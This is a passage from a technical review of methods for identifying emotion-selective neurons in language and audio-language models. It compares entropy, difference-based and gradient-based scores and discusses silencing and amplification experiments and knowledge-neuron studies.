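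With six emotions, this order can label many of the frequently active neurons as emotion neurons. By definition, 5 per cent of all the entries in the table exceed the 95th percentile. Each neuron has six entries, so the share of neurons that pass will be between 5 per cent (if each exceeds the threshold on all six emotions) and 30 per cent (if each exceeds it on only one). Profiles across emotions are probably much more even than profiles across languages, because angry and happy English dialogues share most of their words and grammar. If so, close to 5 per cent of neurons will pass, and a selection equal to 1 per cent of all neurons will include about one in five of them.

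The threshold can also remove good candidates. A neuron that is active on 20 per cent of angry tokens and 1 per cent of all others has an entropy of 0.82, far below A or B. In a large dataset thousands of activations would support that score, but a threshold near one half would still exclude the neuron. Such exclusions may matter little for language-selective neurons, since nearly every token of a French text is recognisably French. Emotion is often concentrated in a few words, so a neuron that responds to those words need not be active on half of all tokens. For emotions, requiring a minimum number of activations, spread over enough separate dialogues, would guard more directly against low scores that arise by chance.

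The exact value also matters. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied the method to programming languages and describes it as highly dependent on its thresholds. The minimum in that study was 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B. Lee and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues studied the same model family, so this figure gives a rough idea of where the cut might fall.

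### Assigning neurons to emotions

Entropy gives each neuron one score, so researchers need a second rule to decide which emotion it belongs to. Tang and colleagues assign a neuron to every language for which its activation probability exceeds the threshold. Their counts for individual languages in LLaMA-2 70B add up to 34,527, or about 1.5 languages per neuron. The emotion studies differ both in this rule and in their use of a threshold:

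| Study | Probabilities scaled before entropy? | Activity threshold | Assignment to emotions | Neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | None stated | Not stated | Lowest 1% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Not in the printed formula | None stated | Not stated | Lowest 1% |
| Zhao, Schuller and Sisman | Yes | None stated in the main text | By activation probability | 0.5% per emotion |
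| Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues | Yes | Yes, a global percentile | Highest activation probability among low-entropy neurons | 0.5% per emotion |

Lee and colleagues' six sets for the 8-billion-parameter model contain 9,069 neurons in total, about twice the 4,588 that make up 1 per cent of the model's neurons. The average selected neuron therefore belongs to about two sets, so they cannot have assigned each neuron only to the emotion on which it is most active. A threshold for each emotion, as in Tang and colleagues' method, would produce this overlap. It would also fit the large drop in accuracy when the disgust neurons were masked, since masking nearly silent neurons would be unlikely to have that effect. Lee and colleagues may well have applied the activity threshold without mentioning it, but this is only a guess.

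The two speech studies compared entropy with other scores. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman silenced the neurons selected by entropy for each emotion and measured the model's accuracy at recognising that emotion. On average over three datasets, accuracy changed by +1.0 points in Qwen2.5-Omni, −0.8 in Kimi-Audio and −6.5 in Audio Flamingo 3. Silencing random neurons changed it by half a point or less. The neurons selected by entropy therefore clearly mattered for recognition only in Audio Flamingo 3. Neurons selected by difference-based scores had larger effects in all three models.

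Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues did use a threshold and got no better results, so the missing threshold may not explain this weak result. They amplified the selected neurons on a task where Qwen2.5-Omni had to repeat a sentence in a given emotion. Amplifying the neurons for the intended emotion raised the success rate by 1.8 points according to their main emotion classifier, while amplifying those for a different emotion raised it by 2.2.

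Their assignment rule may be partly responsible. They form a pool of low-entropy neurons and, for each emotion, take those in the pool with the highest activation probability. Suppose the pool contains neuron B and another neuron that is active on 80 per cent of angry tokens and 70 per cent of all others. The second neuron ranks above B for anger and for every other emotion, although B has a much stronger preference. The rule can therefore put the same very active neurons into several sets, and amplifying one of these sets would then have much the same effect as amplifying another. Their results for entropy depend on both selecting neurons by entropy and assigning them by activation probability, and a different assignment rule might do better.

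### An entropy formula without scaling

Zheng and colleagues mention a normalization step, but the formula they give for it is simply the activation probability. Their entropy formula then uses these unscaled values:

$$H'_i = -\sum_e P_{i,e}\,\ln P_{i,e}.$$

The six probabilities no longer sum to one, so the result is not the entropy of a distribution over emotions. Each term is zero when $P$ is 0 or 1 and largest when $P$ is about 0.37. The lowest totals belong to neurons that are almost never active or almost always active, whatever the emotion:

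| Neuron | Active on anger | Active on each other emotion | Entropy with scaling | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.2% | 1.50 | 0.11 |
| B | 60% | 30% | 1.75 | 2.11 |
| Almost never active | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.79 | 0.006 |
| Almost always active | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.79 | 0.006 |
| Active only on anger | 37% | 0% | 0 | 0.37 |

With scaling, the neuron that is active only on anger ranks first and the two neurons without a preference rank last. The printed formula ranks those two first.

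The formula may be an error in the write-up, since the text describes a normalization and the method otherwise follows Lee and colleagues. If Zheng and colleagues used the formula as printed, most of the 1 per cent of neurons they selected would have extreme overall activity, and the concentration they found near the top of the network would be weak evidence about emotion. The masking method they propose ranks neurons by the difference in average activation between target and other sentences, so its results depend less on which formula they used.

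### Why a percentile always finds emotion neurons

Selecting the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy returns the same number of neurons whatever the data. It would return 4,588 neurons from a model of this size even if the model's weights or the dialogues' labels were random. The same is true of the speech studies, which select a fixed 0.5 per cent of neurons per emotion. Finding neurons for every emotion in this way is therefore not evidence that emotion neurons exist, although Lee and colleagues present it as confirmation. Masking the neurons is a better test because it could fail to show an effect.

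Totals for models of different sizes are equally uninformative. Lee and colleagues observe that the 70-billion-parameter model has more emotion neurons than the 8-billion-parameter one. But the larger model has five times as many neurons, so selecting 1 per cent of them necessarily gives five times as many emotion neurons. How the selected neurons divide among emotions and layers can still be informative, since the percentile fixes only the total.

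With a cut-off that does not depend on rank, the search could find no selective neurons. One could set the cut-off using the shuffled-label test, for example at the entropy that only ten neurons fall below on average when the labels are random, and then count the neurons below it with the real labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) applied fixed conditions to a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's output as a few active units, called features, out of a very large number. To count as specific to a language, a feature had to be active on more than 10 per cent of that language's tokens and in at least 98 per cent of its example texts. Its activation probability in every other language also had to be less than half as high.

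Of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 met these conditions. Neuron A would fail the equivalent test for emotions because it is active on only 1 per cent of angry tokens, and neuron B would fail because its activation probability for the other emotions is exactly half that for anger.

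## Scoring neurons by differences between emotions

Researchers can score a neuron by subtracting one of its activation probabilities from another, whereas entropy compares the ratios between them. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman tested two such difference scores against entropy and the plain activation probability by silencing and amplifying the selected neurons in three audio-language models. The difference scores did much better.

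### Activation probability, mean difference and margin

The simplest score for emotion $e$ is the activation probability $P_{i,e}$. This score doesn't account for the other emotions, so neurons that are active on nearly every token rank highest for every emotion.

The mean activation difference (MAD) compares a neuron's activation probability for one emotion with its average over all $k$ emotions:

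$$\mathrm{MAD}_{i,e} = \Big|\,P_{i,e} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{e'} P_{i,e'}\Big|.$$

Despite the name, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman calculate it from the share of tokens on which the gate is positive, not from average activations.

The contrastive activation margin (ConAct) is the gap between a neuron's highest activation probability and its second highest. If $e$ is the emotion on which the neuron is most often active,

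$$\mathrm{ConAct}_{i,e} = P_{i,e} - \max_{e' \neq e} P_{i,e'},$$

and the neuron's score for every other emotion is zero.

Entropy ranked neuron A (active on 1 per cent of angry tokens and 0.2 per cent of others) above neuron B (60 and 30 per cent). Neuron A's average is 0.33 per cent, its MAD for anger is 0.67 percentage points and its margin is 0.8 points. Neuron B's average is 35 per cent, its MAD is 25 points and its margin is 30 points. Both difference scores are 37.5 times as high for B as for A, which reverses the ranking.

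If a neuron prefers one emotion and is equally active on all the others, its MAD is always $(k-1)/k$ times its margin, so the two scores rank such neurons identically. They disagree about other profiles:

| Activation profile | Activation probability, anger (%) | Entropy | MAD, anger (points) | Margin, anger (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1% on anger, 0.2% on each other emotion | 1 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
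| B: 60% on anger, 30% on each other emotion | 60 | 1.75 | 25 | 30 |
| 80% on anger, 70% on each other emotion | 80 | 1.79 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 40% on the four unpleasant emotions, 10% on the other two | 40 | 1.66 | 10 | 0 |
| 0% on anger, 30% on each other emotion | 0 | 1.61 | 25 | 0 |

MAD ignores the sign of the difference, so the neuron in the last row ties with B even though it is never active on angry text. The neuron that responds to unpleasant emotions in general has a MAD of 20 for happiness and for surprise, twice its value for anger. A researcher using MAD might well label it a happiness neuron, but the margin excludes both this neuron and the one in the last row.

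However, the margin depends on which emotions are labelled. Suppose a neuron is active on 60 per cent of angry tokens, 55 per cent of frustrated ones and 30 per cent of the rest. Its margin is 5 points in IEMOCAP, where frustration is one of the five labels, but would be 30 points in a dataset without that label. Both difference scores are also low for rarely active neurons, however selective they are. For example, a neuron active only on the word "furious", which makes up one in a thousand angry tokens, has a margin of 0.1 points.

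The margin comes from *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, in which Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond to questions and images from particular countries. In two of their three models, about a tenth of the neurons had activation probabilities whose standard deviation across cultures exceeded their mean. The researchers worried that such neurons could score highly on MAD just because they vary a lot, so they introduced the margin. The margin does remove neurons that respond equally to several cultures, but the reasoning is a little odd, since variation across cultures is what the researchers were looking for.

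### Average activations, average precision and sparse probes

Difference scores predate the emotion studies, and many use average activations instead of counts. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes one that takes a neuron's average activation on sentences with a concept and subtracts its average on sentences without it. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) follows Antverg and Belinkov in ranking neurons by the absolute difference between their average for one concept and their average over all the others. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) proposes a similar score and finds that its top neurons overlap most with those from Antverg and Belinkov's ranking.

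Average precision measures how well a neuron's activation sorts texts. The researcher ranks all texts from highest to lowest activation, works out the share of angry texts in the list down to each angry text, and averages these shares. With $n$ angry texts at ranks $r_1 < r_2 < \dots < r_n$,

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{j}{r_j}.$$

If two of five texts are angry and they rank first and third, the average precision is $(1/1 + 2/3)/2$, or 0.83. In a large sample with six equally common emotions, a neuron that carries no information about anger scores about 1/6. A neuron that ranks all the unpleasant texts above the others, without distinguishing among the four unpleasant emotions, scores about 1/4 for anger.

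Suau and colleagues used this measure to define "expert units" in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020). Their opening example is a text about football that GPT-2 Large generated while they forced 50 of its 414,720 units (0.012 per cent). The intervention, described in *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* (2021), sets the top-ranked units to the values they typically have when the concept is present. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) applies average precision to feed-forward layers, using each neuron's value before the nonlinearity at the last token of a sentence. This avoids a cut-off between active and inactive. But average precision depends only on how a neuron's activations rank the texts, so multiplying them all by ten would not change the score.

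All these scores assess one neuron at a time. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that takes many neurons as input but has to rely on few of them. With activations $a_j$ for text $j$ and labels $y_j$ of +1 for angry and −1 for other texts, one version finds the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\sum_j \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-y_j\, w\cdot a_j}\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_i |w_i| + \lambda_2 \sum_i w_i^2.$$

The $\lambda_1$ penalty pushes most weights to zero. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi et al., 2019) ranks neurons by their weights in a classifier trained with this penalty. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) instead limits the classifier to a fixed number of neurons, sometimes only one, to test how much information so few can provide.

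If two neurons behave almost identically, a sparse probe may keep one and discard the other. This is efficient for classification but a drawback for silencing, because the discarded neuron could still perform the same function after the other is silenced. A difference score would select both, which may be one reason why Antverg and Belinkov's ranking by averages found more neurons that the model used than classifier-based rankings did.

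### Silencing the selected neurons

For each emotion, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman selected the top 0.5 per cent of neurons by each score. In Llama 3 8B, that would be about 2,300 neurons. They then set the gates of these neurons to zero while the model chose one of five emotions for clips they had not used to select the neurons.

Let $\Delta_{s\to e}$ be the change in accuracy on clips of emotion $e$ after altering the neurons selected for emotion $s$. The self-effect averages the cases in which the two emotions match, and the cross-effect averages the rest:

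$$\mathrm{Self} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_e \Delta_{e\to e}, \qquad \mathrm{Cross} = \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{s\neq e}\Delta_{s\to e}.$$

If silencing does general damage, the self-effect and the cross-effect are both negative and about equal. If the neurons matter only for their own emotion, the self-effect is negative and the cross-effect is near zero. The cross-effect is a better control than silencing random neurons, because the anger and sadness neurons come from the same procedure and are probably similar in overall activity.

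The changes below are in percentage points, averaged over the three speech collections, with the self-effect before the slash and the cross-effect after it. Random neurons have only one figure because they belong to no emotion.

| Score used for selection | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Activation probability | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
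| Entropy | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| MAD | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Margin | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.7 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 |

Silencing the neurons selected by MAD reduced accuracy by 13 to 15 points on the emotion they were selected for and by at most 2 points on the others. Selecting neurons by the margin gave similar results. Silencing neurons selected by activation probability did not affect their own emotion more than the others in any model. In Audio Flamingo 3, it reduced accuracy from about 54 per cent to 19 per cent, which is no better than guessing among five options. Silencing neurons selected by entropy had a clearly larger effect on their own emotion only in this model, where the difference was 4.6 points, compared with 13.2 for MAD and 15.3 for the margin.

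The choice between MAD and the margin matters much less. On MELD, silencing margin-selected neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni caused a drop of 19.6 points, compared with 16.9 for MAD, but on MSP-Podcast MAD had the larger self-effect in all three models. MAD's cross-effects were somewhat more negative, possibly because it also selects neurons that are unusually quiet on their own emotion and more active on others.

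These neurons don't account for all of the models' ability to recognise emotions. Qwen2.5-Omni was right on 46 per cent of clips before the neurons were silenced, and on about 33 per cent of clips of the affected emotion afterwards, which is still well above chance.

It is also unclear whether silencing neurons harms recognition or only makes one answer less likely. If a model answered "anger" less often regardless of the clip, its accuracy would fall on angry clips and rise slightly on others, because it would mistake fewer of them for angry ones. Silencing the margin-selected neurons produces this pattern in every model. Counting how often the model answers "anger" on clips of other emotions could separate the two explanations. The count would fall if the model had only become less likely to answer "anger", but it need not fall if the model had become worse at telling anger from other emotions.

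### Amplifying the same neurons

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman also amplified the selected neurons by multiplying their gate activations by a constant above one. The changes were smaller (again self-effect before cross-effect):

| Score used for selection | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Activation probability | +0.1 / 0.0 | −1.0 / −0.8 | −0.2 / 0.0 |
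| Entropy | +0.4 / 0.0 | −0.4 / −0.3 | +1.1 / −0.3 |
| MAD | +2.5 / −0.3 | +2.3 / −0.7 | +3.0 / −0.4 |
| Margin | +2.7 / −0.6 | +1.9 / −0.4 | +3.4 / −0.7 |

Two of the published results seem to contain errors. The margin's cross-effect for Kimi-Audio should probably be −0.8, judging by the gap in the same table. The MSP-Podcast figures for activation probability and entropy are identical in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, so one set is probably a copy of the other. Neither error affects the comparison much.

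The self-effect gains of 2 to 3 points apply only to clips whose emotion matches the amplified neurons, so the researchers must already know a clip's emotion to obtain them. Amplifying the anger neurons raises accuracy on angry clips but lowers it on clips of the other four emotions. With the margin, the average change in accuracy over all five emotions is $(2.73 - 4\times 0.60)/5$, or 0.07 points, in Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.09 in Audio Flamingo 3. The amplification therefore mainly shifts answers towards one emotion.

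When the researchers amplified the neurons for all the emotions at once, which requires no label, the results were mixed. Doubling the gate activations raised Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy by 2.1 points on both IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast, but lowered Kimi-Audio's accuracy on MELD from 57.4 to 53.2 per cent.

Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues compared the same scores on emotional speech generation, with less uniform results. In Qwen2.5-Omni, amplifying margin-selected neurons raised the rate at which their main emotion classifier detected the intended emotion by 4.3 points, compared with 0.3 points for neurons selected for another emotion. For MAD, the figures were 2.6 and 0.8. In Kimi-Audio, MAD lowered the rate by 0.9 points, while the margin raised it by 1.2 points according to one classifier and 7.7 according to the other. No selection had much effect on MiniCPM-o 4.5. Amplifying margin-selected neurons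 also raised Qwen2.5-Omni's word error rate from 19 to 30 per cent.

### How many neurons and how many clips

Selecting more neurons strengthens the self-effect but also increases the effect on other emotions. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman chose 0.5 per cent as a compromise. In speech generation, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues found only a weak effect at 0.1 per cent and a stronger one at 0.3 and 0.5 per cent. The spillover was more visible at 1 per cent, where, for example, amplifying the happiness neurons made the model 4.4 points better at producing sad speech.

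Scoring the neurons required few clips. In the recognition study, silencing neurons chosen using a small set of correctly identified clips had nearly the same effect as silencing neurons chosen using hundreds. In speech generation, results were noisy with ten successful attempts per emotion and much clearer with 20 to 50. Going from 50 to 100 barely increased the self-effect but reduced the effect on other emotions.

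One probable reason is that each clip provides many tokens, so the sampling error of an activation probability soon becomes much smaller than a margin like B's.

However, different sets of neurons can produce similar effects. Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues selected one set of neurons from attempts that a classifier had accepted and another from attempts that human listeners had accepted. The two sets shared only about 12 per cent of their neurons, yet amplifying either set raised the success rate, by 4.3 points for the first and 3.2 for the second. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues likewise found very little overlap between neurons selected separately in different languages. Many neurons are apparently interchangeable, so whether a particular neuron is selected means little.

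### Why entropy may have done poorly

The studies don't test why entropy did worse, so any explanation is an inference. The simplest one concerns what silencing removes. If a neuron contributes $c_i$ times its write vector on average when active, silencing it removes about $c_i P_{i,e}$ times that vector per token of emotion $e$. The amount it removes from angry tokens beyond what it removes from happy ones is therefore

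$$c_i\,(P_{i,\text{anger}} - P_{i,\text{happiness}}).$$

For equal $c_i$, this is 37.5 times as large for neuron B as for neuron A. A difference score measures the part of this expression that depends on emotion, whereas a neuron can have low entropy and still be rarely active.

Rare activation can't be the whole explanation, though. In the culture study, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues required neurons to exceed the 95th percentile of activation probability before ranking them by entropy. Silencing 1 per cent of LLaVA's neurons, chosen this way, lowered accuracy by 4.4 points both on the neurons' own culture and on other cultures. Silencing neurons chosen by the margin lowered it by only 1.4 points on their own culture and 0.6 on others. In the other two models, silencing the margin-selected neurons lowered accuracy by 5.5 and 4.3 points on their own culture and by 0.6 and 0.7 points on others,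 while silencing those selected by entropy had almost no effect.

The LLaVA result suggests that the assignment rule causes at least part of the problem. The speech-generation study uses the same rule, which can put the same very active neurons into several sets. Assigning the low-entropy neurons by margin instead would show how much of the problem comes from the rule.

### Evidence from text-only models

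The best comparison on text concerns languages, not emotions. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) selects neurons by how little their gate activations for one language overlap with those for the others. If $p_k(v)$ is the density of gate value $v$ in language $k$, the overlap between two languages is

$$S_{k,k'} = \int \min\big(p_k(v),\, p_{k'}(v)\big)\,dv.$$

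This score is closely related to the margin. If we record only whether the gate is positive, the overlap is $\min(P_k, P_{k'}) + \min(1-P_k, 1-P_{k'}) = 1 - |P_k - P_{k'}|$. For the language on which a neuron is most active, the largest overlap with any other language is therefore one minus the margin. With the full distribution, we can also find neurons that we would miss by counting positive gate values, including those that differ between languages only in their negative gate values.

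The researchers replaced the selected activations with the neuron's average over other languages and measured the ratio of damage in the target language to damage in the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, with equal numbers of neurons, this ratio was 4 to 8 times as high for their selection as for entropy. It was only 1.1 to 1.9 times as high as for a modified entropy score, $H_i - \lambda \max_k P_{i,k}$, which favors neurons that are often active in at least one language. Taking account of activity thus at least roughly doubled the selectivity of entropy, which supports the idea that much of entropy's weakness comes from ignoring activity.

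For emotions in text, the nearest thing to a comparison comes from Zheng and colleagues. Setting their entropy-selected neurons to zero raised accuracy for five of the six emotions, by 1.2 to 7.9 points. Weakening neurons chosen by a difference score lowered accuracy for all six, by 7.9 to 14.3 points. But the difference score selected 10 per cent of neurons instead of 1 per cent, and the procedure increased the intervention's strength on development data whenever accuracy failed to fall. Their results table has no random selection of the same size. Moreover, their score divides the difference by the neuron's overall average:

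$$D_i = \frac{|A_{i,\text{target}} - A_{i,\text{other}}|}{A_{i,\text{all}}}.$$

If both neurons have the same activation whenever they are active, and the six emotions are equally common, $D$ is 2.4 for neuron A and 0.86 for neuron B. The score $D$ therefore ranks the neurons in the same order as entropy does, and the experiment can't show that absolute differences work better.

Difference scores may well keep their advantage for emotions in text, since the expression for what silencing removes applies there too. But written text often concentrates emotion in a few words, so rarely active neurons, which difference scores miss, could matter more in text than in speech.

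## Scoring neurons by gradients

Entropy and difference scores depend only on how often a neuron is active on each kind of text. But a neuron could be active on most angry text without affecting the model's answer, for example if no later layer uses the direction it writes. Gradient scores measure how much a neuron influences an output the researcher chooses, such as the probability that the next word is "anger".

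### Gradient times activation

Let $F$ be the chosen output and $a_i$ the activation of neuron $i$ at one token of one prompt. The gradient $\partial F/\partial a_i$ is the rate at which $F$ changes when the activation changes very slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that developers use to train neural networks, gives the gradients for all neurons at all tokens in a single backward pass through the model. A neuron affects the rest of the network only through the term $a_i v_i$ that it adds to the residual stream, so with $x'$ for the stream after the layer,

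$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i} = v_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x'}.$$

The gradient is therefore large if the neuron's write vector points in a direction to which the output is sensitive. It can be large even for a neuron that is inactive on the prompt and contributes nothing. Multiplying by the activation corrects for this:

$$\mathrm{GA}_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}.$$

A neuron's gradient times its activation estimates how far $F$ would fall if the researcher set the neuron to zero. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.03, setting it to zero should lower the probability of "anger" by about 0.06.

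The score also avoids the sign ambiguity of gated neurons. Flipping the signs of both a neuron's linear input weights and its write vector reverses the signs of its activation and gradient, so their product stays the same.

The estimate assumes that $F$ changes linearly as the activation falls to zero. Take a neuron with $F(a) = \min(1, a/2)$ and an activation of 4. The output stops rising at $a = 2$, so the gradient at $a = 4$ is zero. Gradient times activation is therefore zero, although silencing the neuron would lower $F$ from 1 to 0. Researchers call this saturation. The estimate can also be too high. If $F(a) = \max(0, a-1)$ and the activation is 1.1, silencing the neuron would lower $F$ by only 0.1, but gradient times activation is 1.1.

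### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed adding up the gradients along a path instead of using the gradient at one point. They developed the method, integrated gradients, to measure the influence of inputs such as pixels and words, but it works equally well for the neurons of a layer. The researcher chooses a baseline $a'$, often zero for every neuron, and moves all the activations in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values $a$:

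$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (a_i - a'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(a' + \alpha(a-a')\big)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the saturation example, the gradient is 1/2 for the first half of the path and zero for the second. The integral is 1/4, and multiplying it by the activation of 4 gives 1, the full effect of the neuron. In practice, one approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a number of steps. With 20 steps, the result is between 0.9 and 1, depending on which gradient one uses at the bend.

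By the chain rule, the terms $(a_i - a'_i)\,\partial F/\partial a_i$ add up to the rate at which $F$ changes along the path, so integrating them gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(a) - F(a').$$

This property is called completeness. With a baseline of zero, the scores of the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Llama 3 8B at a token add up to the change in $F$ from silencing the whole layer at that token. Scores computed as gradient times activation are not guaranteed to add up to this change.

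Every path from the baseline to the actual activations satisfies completeness, so completeness does not determine how to divide the total. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable variables alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They also prove uniqueness under other sets of conditions. The choice of path is therefore partly a convention about how to share credit.

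### Two neurons with the same effect

The convention matters most when neurons can substitute for one another. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1 and $F = \min(1, a_1 + a_2)$. Silencing either one leaves the output at 1, but silencing both lowers it to 0. If we raise both activations together from zero, their sum reaches 1 halfway along the path. Each gradient is 1 until then and zero afterwards, so integrated gradients give each neuron a score of 0.5.

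If we instead move only the first neuron and leave the second at 1, the sum starts at 1 and the gradient is zero throughout. The first neuron then scores zero, and by symmetry the second does too.

| Output and activations | Gradient times activation | Effect of silencing one neuron | Integrated gradients, joint path |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, a/2)$ at 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\max(0, a-1)$ at 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
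| $\min(1, a_1+a_2)$, both at 1 | 0 each | 0 each | 0.5 each |
| $a_1 a_2$, both at 1 | 1 each | 1 each | 0.5 each |

In the last row, the neurons are jointly necessary instead of interchangeable, yet each gets the same score of 0.5. A joint path therefore doesn't distinguish a dispensable neuron from a necessary one. It does find both kinds, whereas a search that silences one neuron at a time misses the interchangeable ones.

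### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, adapted the method to hidden neurons in a different way. They move the network's input from a baseline to its actual value, and let each neuron's activation follow whatever course the network produces. A neuron's conductance is the part of the resulting change in $F$ that passes through it:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{d a_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

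In a network where each layer receives input only from the one before, the conductances of the neurons in any layer add up to the total change in the output. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries information past each feed-forward layer, so the conductances of that layer's neurons add up only to the share of the change that passes through them.

One of the two networks in the study classified the sentiment of reviews, so the study is an early example of research related to emotion neurons. The network had 256 filters, units that respond to patterns of three to six consecutive words. Dhamdhere and colleagues silenced filters one at a time on 100 sentences and compared the change in the network's score with the predictions of several measures. The average correlation was 0.88 for conductance, 0.99 for gradient times activation and only 0.19 for activation alone. They consider the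 0.99 artificially high because silencing a single unit is much like taking a gradient. The network also had just one small layer between the filters and its output, so there was little room for saturation.

Across about 4,000 sentences, almost every filter contributed to either positive or negative sentiment, but not both. Three filters contributed strongly to the phrase "not good", and another group to "not bad". Dhamdhere and colleagues also found that many filters influenced each prediction, and described the network's behavior as redundant. In their image classifier, silencing an average of 3.7 filters was enough to change the answer.

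### Knowledge neurons

The best-known use of integrated gradients on feed-forward neurons is the search for facts by Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They worked with BERT, an older model that fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it. For a fact such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, their procedure was as follows:

1. Write several differently worded prompts that leave out the answer, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".
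2. For each prompt, score every feed-forward neuron at the blank by integrated gradients, with the probability of "Dublin" as the output, zero as the baseline and 20 steps.
3. Keep the neurons that score above 20 per cent of the highest score for that prompt.
4. Keep only those that pass for a large share of the prompts. The share starts at 70 per cent and moves in steps of 5 points until each fact in a relation, such as "capital of", has an average of two to five neurons.

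The fourth step removes neurons that respond to only one wording. It can't remove neurons that simply make the word "Dublin" more likely, because every prompt has that answer. The adjustment also fixes the number of neurons in advance, so the small number is not evidence that the model stores a fact in a few neurons.

Dai and colleagues used 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts and found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Pairs of facts shared an average of 1.23 neurons if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they had different relations. Silencing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29 per cent of its original value, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. When the researchers selected neurons by activation instead, silencing lowered the probability by 1.5 per cent and doubling lowered it by 1.3 per cent.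 This was good evidence that influence scores find neurons that activation alone misses.

Dai and colleagues tried to edit facts by changing the write vectors of about four neurons. The new answer became the model's top choice in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons. In the open-source replication *knowledge neurons*, silencing and amplifying neurons gave results similar to the original ones, except that silencing affected unrelated facts slightly more.

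### What the one-neuron integral measures

In the formula that Dai and colleagues print, only neuron $i$ moves from zero to its actual value $\bar a_i$, and nothing else is set by hand. Writing $P(z)$ for the probability of the answer when the neuron's activation is $z$, the score is

$$\bar a_i\int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar a_i)\,d\alpha = P(\bar a_i) - P(0).$$

The integral is exactly the effect of setting that neuron to zero. One extra run with the neuron silenced would give the same information, while 20 gradients only approximate it. In the example with two interchangeable neurons, both would score zero.

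The running time that Dai and colleagues report suggests that they did not use the printed formula. BERT-base has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so moving each one separately in 20 steps would take 737,280 gradient calculations per prompt. They report 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, which would require about half a million calculations per second, far more than their GPUs could manage. If they moved all the neurons of a layer together, as in the joint path above, nine prompts would need only 2,160 calculations. They almost certainly did this, and if so, their scores can credit interchangeable neurons that the printed formula would miss.

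Later work repeats the one-neuron notation, so a researcher who implements the formula as written would get a different ranking wherever neurons duplicate one another.

### Facts, grammar and word associations

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same procedure to grammar. They used sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun, as in "those horses". In BERT they found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. The procedure selected the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and the singular neuron for 93 per cent of the combinations with "this" and 75 per cent with "that".

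Silencing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, even though the search had not included them. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is more common with plural nouns though also grammatical with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons store patterns of word use that overlap with grammar or facts but are neither.

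Their second objection is that the neurons have too little effect. Silencing them changed the model's choice between the right and the wrong form in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. Niu and colleagues also quote an evaluation by other researchers, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new fact in 1.7 to 47.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. These results are compatible with the earlier result for silencing, because the right answer can easily remain the most likely one if its probability falls by 29 per cent, for example from 0.60 to 0.43.

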